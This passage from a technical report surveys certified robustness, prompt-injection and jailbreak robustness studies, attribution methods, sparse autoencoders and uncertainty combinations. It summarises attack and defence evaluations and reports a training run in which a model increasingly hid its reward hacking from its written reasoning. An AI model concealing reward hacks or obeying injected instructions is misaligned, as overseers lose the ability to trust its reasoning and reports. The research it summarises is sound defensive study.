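Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, because an ordinary classifier has not been trained on such images and handles them badly. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this training by removing the noise from each copy before it reaches the classifier. Salman's team still had to train the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, so neither the denoiser nor the classifier needed further training.

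The only adjustment is to match the noise levels. A diffusion model expects an image of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, so the method multiplies the noisy copy by √α and chooses α so that (1 − α)/α = σ². For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The denoiser then runs once. Image generators normally run it many times, but this standard procedure adds invented detail, and the classifier recognised the resulting images less well.

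The ImageNet system combined a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier that correctly classifies 88.6% of ordinary photographs. It used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table shows the share of test images that the system classified correctly and certified to at least the given radius.

| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
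|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros arise because 10,000 copies are too few to certify a radius above about 3.2σ. At a radius of 0.5, the best earlier method had certified 57%, using a classifier trained for the purpose. At a radius of 3, specially trained classifiers still did better, certifying up to 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that at high noise the denoiser fills in features of the wrong class.

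Denoised smoothing needs no training, labels or access to the classifier's weights, but each certificate takes 10,000 passes through two large networks. The experiments on the tiny CIFAR-10 images instead used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate and processed 825 per second, so each certificate took about two minutes. That delay may be acceptable for auditing a few important decisions, but not for a busy service.

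*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the approach to CLIP, the image-and-caption model from the previous section. The method uses a text-to-image generator as the denoiser and adapts it to the task with a few reference images that the generator itself produces, so it needs no training data.

### From pixels to words

A bound on pixel changes is useful because a small change rarely alters what a photograph shows. Text has no equally good measure of distance. Adding "not" to "take with food" reverses the advice. A paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word. A certificate covering any change of up to three words would therefore include some edits that should change the answer, and would not cover an injected paragraph.

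Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training and smoothing both depend on knowing which changes an attacker may make. Nobody can list these changes in advance for a language model, so developers train on known attacks and attackers look for new ones.

Teams rely on defences that are not guaranteed to work. One is to paraphrase the input before it reaches the model, but this can lower performance on ordinary inputs, and attackers can adapt to it. Another is to add warnings to the prompt. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 language models on 41,824 attacked agent runs, found that such warnings were the most effective single defence it tried, though their effect on the agents' normal work varied between models. Safety classifiers built for chat did poorly at detecting instructions hidden in an agent's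 environment.

### More reasoning at inference

Letting a model reason for longer can also make it more robust to attacks. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model on the attacks. In some tasks, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker controlled. In others, they answered questions using a web page that contained injected instructions. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

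Extra reasoning helped much less against harmful requests than on tasks with clear rules, where it is obvious when the model has broken one. This is because attackers could often word a harmful request so that answering it was not clearly a violation.

Smaller open models show a similar pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit increased, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the share of trials in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

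These gains assume that attackers see only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text itself for forbidden content, longer reasoning made the results worse. One model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each extra token is another chance for forbidden content to appear. If that chance were one in 10,000 per token, the total chance would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A secret is leaked if it appears even once, but an injected instruction that appears in the reasoning may do no harm if the final answer ignores it and the model can't call tools while it reasons.

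In newer results, the benefit of more reasoning depends on the task. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful aim through a long text, so a model had to combine them to recognise the aim. Across text lengths, the share of safe responses from gpt-oss-120b rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra on 19.4% of single attempts at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. More reasoning may help most when the model would otherwise miss the problem, and less when an attacker has adapted to a model that reasons.

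Reasoning also can't make up for an input that the model misreads. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, report that extra reasoning reduced the success rate of adversarial images against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They also tested an open 20-billion-parameter model, which gained little robustness from reasoning until they trained its image encoder on attacks, and much more afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to add to robustness that a model already has, at least for images.

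### Robustness as models grow

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested text classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, attacks succeeded more often against one Pythia model than against another that was more than 50 times smaller. In comparing the lengths of two words, model size made no visible difference.

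Size improved robustness more once the team trained the models on attacks. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute. At every size tested, when the defender doubled training compute, an attacker could keep up by less than doubling attack compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it could eventually reverse, but that is an extrapolation from models far smaller than today's largest.

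Attacks on larger models can also take more compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the compute needed to get harmful answers to half of a set of requests. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family multiplied this compute by 20 for a compute-heavy attack and by 2.8 for a simple one. Much of the 20-fold increase arises because each query to a model 14 times as large takes about 14 times as much compute. Within ten attempts, the simple attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 99% for the smallest model.

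Later stages of post-training sometimes undid earlier gains. In a family of Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters, the simple attack succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests after tuning on examples, 67% after preference tuning and 90% after a final stage of training with rewards.

More recent tests on other tasks also show no reliable benefit from model size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter reward models, which score answers during post-training, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. *INFUSE* concludes that greater capability alone does not make agents robust to injected instructions.

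*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much clearer trend for image models, with attack success falling by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But its attacks were fixed changes, such as masks, random noise and artistic renditions, that were not tailored to the model. The result is therefore better evidence about distribution shift than about adversarial inputs.

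### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks can fail once attackers adapt to it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the papers introducing those defences had reported rates near zero. Chen and colleagues found the same gap on Llama-3.1-8B between a fixed test of six standard injections and adaptive tests using three methods that adjust to the model.

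| Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 98.7% to 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign, trained on fixed attacks | 1.8% | 84.6% to 95.1% |
| SecPO, trained on attacks adapted to the model | 1.4% | 7.0% to 12.3% |

The two defences perform almost equally well on the fixed test, but one of them is almost useless under adaptive attack. The improvement came from both a new training loss and the stronger attacks. SecPO was not trained on any of the three adaptive methods, so its robustness extended beyond the attacks used in its training.

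According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and obeys only the limits stated in advance, such as a maximum change to an image. If the developers then modify the defence, they need a new adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats attacks designed without knowledge of the defence as only a sanity check. It also warns that an adaptive attack that does no better than these has usually been badly designed. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same standard to language models and notes that many academic evaluations do not meet it.

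Averaging success rates across attacks can understate the risk. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs, but on different ones, the average is 30%, while an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends counting the best attack for each input. Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate, which in *Climbing the Hill* rose at low effort from 19.4% to 48.4% when the attacker had ten tries.

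Automatic scoring can make attack success rates look too high or too low. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the official scoring rule counts an attack as successful if the model's answer contains a particular word. A manual check of 1,024 answers found that the rule had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate".

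A defence must also leave the model useful, since a model could resist every harmful request by refusing all requests. Chen and colleagues therefore ran six ordinary benchmarks, on which the Llama model averaged 46.9% without the defence and 47.5% with it.

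## Explaining the outputs of an unchanged model

Even if a model resists attacks and its confidence estimates are accurate, a pharmacist may still ask why it advised against taking a drug with grapefruit juice. The pharmacist may want to know which words in the input mattered, which internal features were active, or what reasons the model gives. An attribution method, which scores each part of the input, might give "grapefruit" the highest score. A feature method might find strong activity along a direction associated with drug interactions. The model's written reasoning might cite a liver enzyme. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and their explanations may not agree.

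### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its output. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful. For example, people expect "grapefruit" to matter in an input that also names a drug, so an explanation that highlights the word looks right even if the output depended only on the drug's name.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation's scores to predict how the output changes when someone changes the input, within a stated tolerance. If "grapefruit" has a score of 0.3, deleting it should lower the answer's probability by about 0.3. The second, validity, requires the model's training to have included changes of this kind. Otherwise, the probability may drop only because a sentence with a missing word is unusual.

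Common methods for explaining a model's outputs have one of two problems. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, which can be very different from the effect of deleting a word. Methods that delete or mask words create inputs unlike the training data. Training the model on masked inputs would help, but that isn't an option when the model can't be changed. Explanations of an unchanged model are therefore only more or less faithful, and how faithful they appear depends on the test.

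### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to each input is the simplest attribution, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x seems to contribute nothing, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

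Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. The attribution to input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

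For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the points on the line are (2α, 3α).

- The gradient for x₁ is x₂ = 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 3.
- The gradient for x₂ is x₁ = 2α, which averages 1. Multiplying by the change of 3 also gives 3.

The two attributions add up to 6, the difference between f(2, 3) and f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for nearly all neural networks.

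The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline were (1, 1), x₁ would receive 2 and x₂ would receive 3, although the model and the input are the same. An attribution therefore explains why the model gave this output instead of the one it gives for the baseline.

A program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the attributions in the product example add up to 6.3, which is 5% too high, and with 300 they add up to 6.02. Comparing the total of the attributions with the actual change in output shows whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points sufficient, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

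Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so the method requires access to the weights. Explaining one classification with 50 points is manageable, but explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately would take 10,000 pairs of passes.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the problem of dividing a shared cost or reward fairly. The method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the product example, whichever input switches first adds 0 and the second adds 6, so each receives an average of 3, as with integrated gradients.

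The two methods can also give different attributions. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each variable, because the output stays at 0 until both have switched from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

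An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of switched and unswitched inputs, where n is the number of inputs. A 20-word text takes about a million forward passes, and a 30-word text takes about a billion. Sampling random orders reduces this number, but each order still takes about one pass per input, so 100 orders for a 200-word text take about 20,000 passes.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP, a popular family of approximations to Shapley values, as rigorous but slow. LIME, which fits a simple model to the pretrained model's outputs on altered copies of an input, is faster but somewhat less precise. Both methods need only the pretrained model's outputs, so they can work with a commercial service that returns log-probabilities.

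Researchers have also tried to choose a method by listing the properties that an attribution should have. However, counterexamples disproved some early claims that only integrated gradients had the desired properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, within a class of methods, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies each of four other sets of properties. Such proofs rule out some kinds of arbitrary result, but they don't measure how well the scores predict a particular model's behaviour.

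### Randomisation tests

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this principle in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model's output. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained model.

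Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by GradCAM maps, also failed. These maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

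After the top layers were randomized, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions no longer matched the originals, but people could still make out the photographed bird in the attribution map. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the model does. A white digit on a black background therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random, and its outline alone reflects the image rather than the model.

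*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test results depend on the task. If a photograph contains only one object, any reasonable map may highlight it. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The original failures are still a good reason not to judge maps by eye, but they don't prove that guided backpropagation is useless for every task.

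### Newer tests of attributions

Most tests of attributions for language models delete words and measure the change in the output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the answer's probability after deleting the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.4 without the top two words and 0.8 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is then 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

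*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the measures used to evaluate attribution methods are not equivalent. One checks whether a method's attribution scores add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients pass this check automatically, but so would a useless method that always attributed the whole change to the first word.

Attribution methods can also favour certain words or positions for reasons unrelated to the model's decision. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for this in a controlled setting where neither the words nor their positions should indicate the correct class. A method that still consistently favours some of them is probably unfaithful. According to the paper, deletion tests should have difficulty here, because the model has no particular word to rely on.

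The evidence of progress is clearer for models that reason in several steps. Suppose a model works out 12 from the word "dozen" in the prompt, writes it down, then uses it in the final answer. An attribution of that answer may give most of the credit to the written "12" and almost none to "dozen". An attribution graph also traces the credit from "12" back to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters. On two question sets, the graph improved the scores of all five attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average improvement on mathematics problems was 16%. These scores come from altering the prompt, so they share the validity problem of other deletion tests.

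### Sparse autoencoders

Attribution scores don't show what the model computed from the words. A single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, by representing each feature as a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

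z = relu(Wₑh + b), ĥ = W_d z + c

Here z contains the strength of each feature, most of them zero. The columns of W_d are the feature directions, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features or large values. Suppose h is (1.6, 1.3) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two can reconstruct h exactly with strengths of 1.6 and 1.3, which gives a loss of 0.29 when λ = 0.1. The third direction alone, with a strength of 2, gives (1.6, 1.2). Its squared error is 0.01 and its penalty is 0.20, so the loss is 0.21. Minimising the loss therefore leads the autoencoder to use one feature with a small error rather than two that reconstruct h exactly. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

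A team trains and uses an SAE as follows:

1. Run the unchanged model on a large body of text and collect the activations from one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder on them.
3. Gather the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and have a language model describe what they have in common.
4. For a new input, encode its activations and list the active features with their descriptions.

The descriptions are hypotheses that need testing on new texts, including texts that resemble the examples but should not activate the feature.

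### Reconstruction error and real features

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the missing part may matter to the model. This complicates experiments in which researchers change a feature to see its effect. If they replace the activation with an edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a better edit that adds only the intended change to the original activation:

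h′ = h + W_d(z′ − z)

Even this edit can mislead, because it may change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Removing a feature the model normally uses may also have no effect, because another route does the same job. A successful edit shows that the team can control the output, but further tests are needed to show how the model normally produces it.

Low reconstruction error also doesn't mean the SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43% of the directions. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

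They then applied a randomisation test to SAEs for real language models, fixing some of the weights at random values or keeping them close to a random starting point.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

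The usual measures barely distinguish the trained SAE from the partly random one, which is a serious problem for those measures. The result is weaker evidence that the trained features are meaningless, because the partly random SAE can still learn a good deal. In the least strict version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a new, learned direction.

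### The cost of training and using an SAE

Training is the larger obstacle for most teams. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card to train an SAE with 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. At that rate, covering all 26 layers would take about 13 days. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total for its latest suite.

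Using a published SAE avoids this, but running it still takes computation. For Qwen3.5-27B, encoding one layer's activations of 5,120 numbers with an SAE of 81,920 features takes about 0.84 billion operations per token, or about 1.6% of the model's own computation. Encoding all 64 layers would roughly double the total computation, and storing the SAEs at two bytes per number would take about 107 gigabytes. A linear probe on one layer needs only about 10,000 operations per token.

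### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If an SAE separates a model's concepts cleanly, a classifier trained on its features should do well on practical tasks, especially with few labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

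The main experiment simulated a practitioner who tries several classifiers and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average test score. They had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but on some of those they did not have the best test score. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement with few labels or unbalanced classes either, and they did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when some labels were wrong.

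They also often performed worse under distribution shift in tests on eight datasets. In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the test sentences were in another language. It used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Removing such irrelevant features raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. Readable features thus made the problem easier to diagnose, although simpler methods also uncovered many of the dataset faults that SAEs revealed.

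Probes also did better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in two more recent studies. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, plain probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are correct. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the paper's checks for that task.

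SAE features can also work less well than raw activations for controlling a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between two languages' raw activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

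Some studies do favour SAEs. Tillman and Mossing found them better than raw activations for monitoring with limited compute. The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Some of the favourable studies compared SAE features with activations from only the last token, and the advantage shrinks when the plain probe can also use the whole text. A probe is therefore the better default when a team has labels for a known target, while an SAE is more useful for exploring a model before anyone knows what to label.

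Attribution scores are also an unreliable guide to which SAE features matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores of 116 features with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features in the model. The scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and they did not predict whether it would be positive or negative. The weights of a linear probe predicted the direction to some extent, with a correlation of 0.41, and reading them takes no extra computation.

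### Released dictionaries for open models

Several groups have published SAEs, so most teams with an open model don't need to train their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes SAEs for chat models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a suite for the post-trained versions of Qwen3 and compares it with four other suites.

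| Suite | Models | Parts of each layer | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer output, attention, feed-forward | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Layer output, attention, feed-forward | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Layer output, attention, feed-forward | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Layer output | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, post-trained | Layer output, attention, feed-forward | Public |

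The Llama and Gemma suites also include transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Teams should check whether a suite covers the version of the model they run. Qwen-Scope, for example, mostly uses base models, while most services run post-trained ones.

The Qwen team gives an example of exploratory use in which a model mixed Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the active features by strength and found one associated with Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. This is a single favourable case, but it shows how a list of active features can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to build a probe for.

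### The model's written reasoning

Many models generate reasoning before they answer. If a service already returns this text, it provides an explanation without extra computation or access to the weights. The reasoning can influence the answer because the model takes it as input when generating the answer. An explanation requested afterwards takes extra tokens and can't have influenced that answer.

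The answer depends more on the written reasoning in some tasks than in others. The model probably needs to write out the steps of a long calculation. It can name the capital of France without any written steps, so its reasoning on that question may have little effect on the answer.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to change or delete a step and check whether the answer changes. If it never does, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. Another way is to add a hint to the question, such as a note that a professor prefers option B. If the hint changes the model's answer on 40 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint on 12 of them, the disclosure rate is only 30%. A high rate would be good evidence that the model discloses hints, but weak evidence that it discloses influences nobody planted.

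*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses attributions instead. It scores how much each input word influenced the model's decision and how much each influenced its explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. If the decision depended mainly on "warfarin" and the explanation mainly on "grapefruit", the explanation probably doesn't describe what caused the decision. The comparison can be misleading if the attribution method is inaccurate.

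### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

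According to an excerpt from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 shortcuts became 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have grown from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

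The penalty appears to be the cause, because in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Both runs were small and did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This restriction is an easily missed drawback of using reasoning as an explanation, because the text is more informative if training does not reward or penalise it. A team that tunes its own model should therefore reward or penalise only the final answer, and look for shortcuts in the solutions as well as in the reasoning.

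## Combining the methods and scaling them up

Most of the tests so far have covered one method at a time, often on models much smaller than those behind commercial services. A team could combine several methods, such as an ensemble, a distance-aware last layer and a fitted temperature, but their benefits may overlap. A method that helps a small model may also do less for a large one.

### Plex, a broad test of combinations

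In 2022, Tran and colleagues ran the first broad test of such combinations on large pretrained models. They used image models with 22 to 325 million parameters and text models with 77 to 880 million. The tests covered 40 datasets and 10 types of task, including calibration, selective prediction, detecting unfamiliar classes, accuracy under distribution shift and learning from a few examples. To compare models overall, they averaged 139 measures for images and 54 for text into a reliability score.

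The Plex system adds BatchEnsemble to some of the model's later layers and replaces the last layer. The new last layer is a Gaussian-process layer in text models and, in image models, a heteroscedastic layer, which learns how noisy the labels are for each kind of input.

This combination had the best average rank for both images and text. On familiar images it roughly halved the ECE, which was already low, and on shifted images it lowered it by about 3 percentage points. For text, the type of method mattered more than model size. The 250-million-parameter model with both additions was better calibrated on average than the plain 880-million-parameter model.

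Results on individual tasks were less consistent. In one test, a chatbot's model had to detect requests for services the chatbot didn't offer, some unrelated to its services and others very similar to them.

| Method | AUROC, unrelated requests | AUROC, similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian-process last layer | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
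| Both (Plex) | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble with Gaussian-process layers | 0.999 | 0.916 |

Adding the Gaussian-process layer helped the plain model and the deep ensemble but made BatchEnsemble worse on the similar requests. Dropout sampling did best on those requests and on detecting toxic comments, where few examples are positive and the labels are noisy.

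On retinal scans, the combined model, Plex, sometimes did worse than the plain model. Each model was scored on its accuracy as it rejected more and more of the scans it was least sure about, averaged over all rejection rates. In one test on familiar data, Plex scored 95.4% and the plain model 96.3%. On scans from a different country, Plex scored 90.4%, ahead of the plain model's 89.5% but behind the 91.2% of a model with only the heteroscedastic layer. Beyond a certain rejection rate on these scans, every model's accuracy fell as it rejected more, so the models were discarding right answers and keeping wrong ones.

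Good average ranks are therefore a reason to try a combination, but teams still have to compare the combination with each of its component methods on their own task.

### What has to be present in pretraining

In Tran and colleagues' ImageNet tests, BatchEnsemble did better on all three measures when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning than when they added it only for fine-tuning. A deep ensemble likewise did better when its copies were pretrained separately as well as fine-tuned separately. Last-layer methods helped about as much when used only in fine-tuning as when used in both stages.

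This matters to a team that starts from someone else's pretrained model, because the team can replace the last layer but can't repeat the pretraining. Adding BatchEnsemble late may still be useful. The text version of Plex used it only in fine-tuning, to save compute, and still had the best average rank.

### Model size and pretraining loss

Larger models were more reliable overall. Each step up in size took about four times as much compute, so one model used about as much as an ensemble of four models of the next size down. The larger single model tended to be more reliable than the ensemble.

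Image models with a lower average loss on the pretraining data were almost always more reliable. The correlation between loss and score was −0.98 for overall reliability, −0.97 for robustness and −0.98 for adaptation to new tasks, but only −0.76 for uncertainty. Because the models differed so much in size, these correlations may partly reflect other advantages of larger models.

The main exceptions were calibration error and the AUROC for detecting the model's own errors, which did not closely follow pretraining performance. On CIFAR-10, that AUROC was 93.6% for the smallest Plex model and 89.2% for the largest, probably because the largest model made very few mistakes and those were hard to recognise. A team that upgrades to a better model should therefore recheck how well its confidence scores identify errors.

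### Disagreement as the data grow

Several of the methods in this report estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among sampled predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how that disagreement changes with the number of training examples. They used dropout sampling, deep ensembles and several Bayesian methods, mostly on image classifiers.

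In simple statistical models, ten times as much data cuts epistemic uncertainty to about a tenth. Neural networks also followed power laws, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the uncertainty by a constant factor, but that factor varied unpredictably with the architecture, dropout rate and training method. In one setup, which combined dropout with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, disagreement between predictions rose with more data.

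Within one fixed setup, the curve can help a team plan how much data to label. Suppose disagreement falls from 0.10 to 0.08 nats as the team increases its labeled examples from 1,000 to 2,000. If the power law holds, reaching 0.04 nats takes about 17,000 examples.

This wouldn't have worked for the one large language model in the study. Rosso and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to Microsoft's Phi-2 and tuned it on different amounts of data from two question sets. The uncertainty did not change with the number of examples. They think that pretraining had already determined most of what the model could express, so the comparatively small tuning sets changed little.

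Another possible cause is that very confident models lack curvature, which leaves the prior to determine the variance. Under either explanation, more labels could still help despite the flat curve.

The effect of model size on disagreement depended on the method. With dropout sampling, disagreement fell slowly as vision transformers grew but stayed roughly flat for ResNets, an older type of image model. With a Bayesian optimiser, it rose as ResNets grew. A change in reported uncertainty can therefore come from the approximation as well as the model.

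### How averaging hides disagreement

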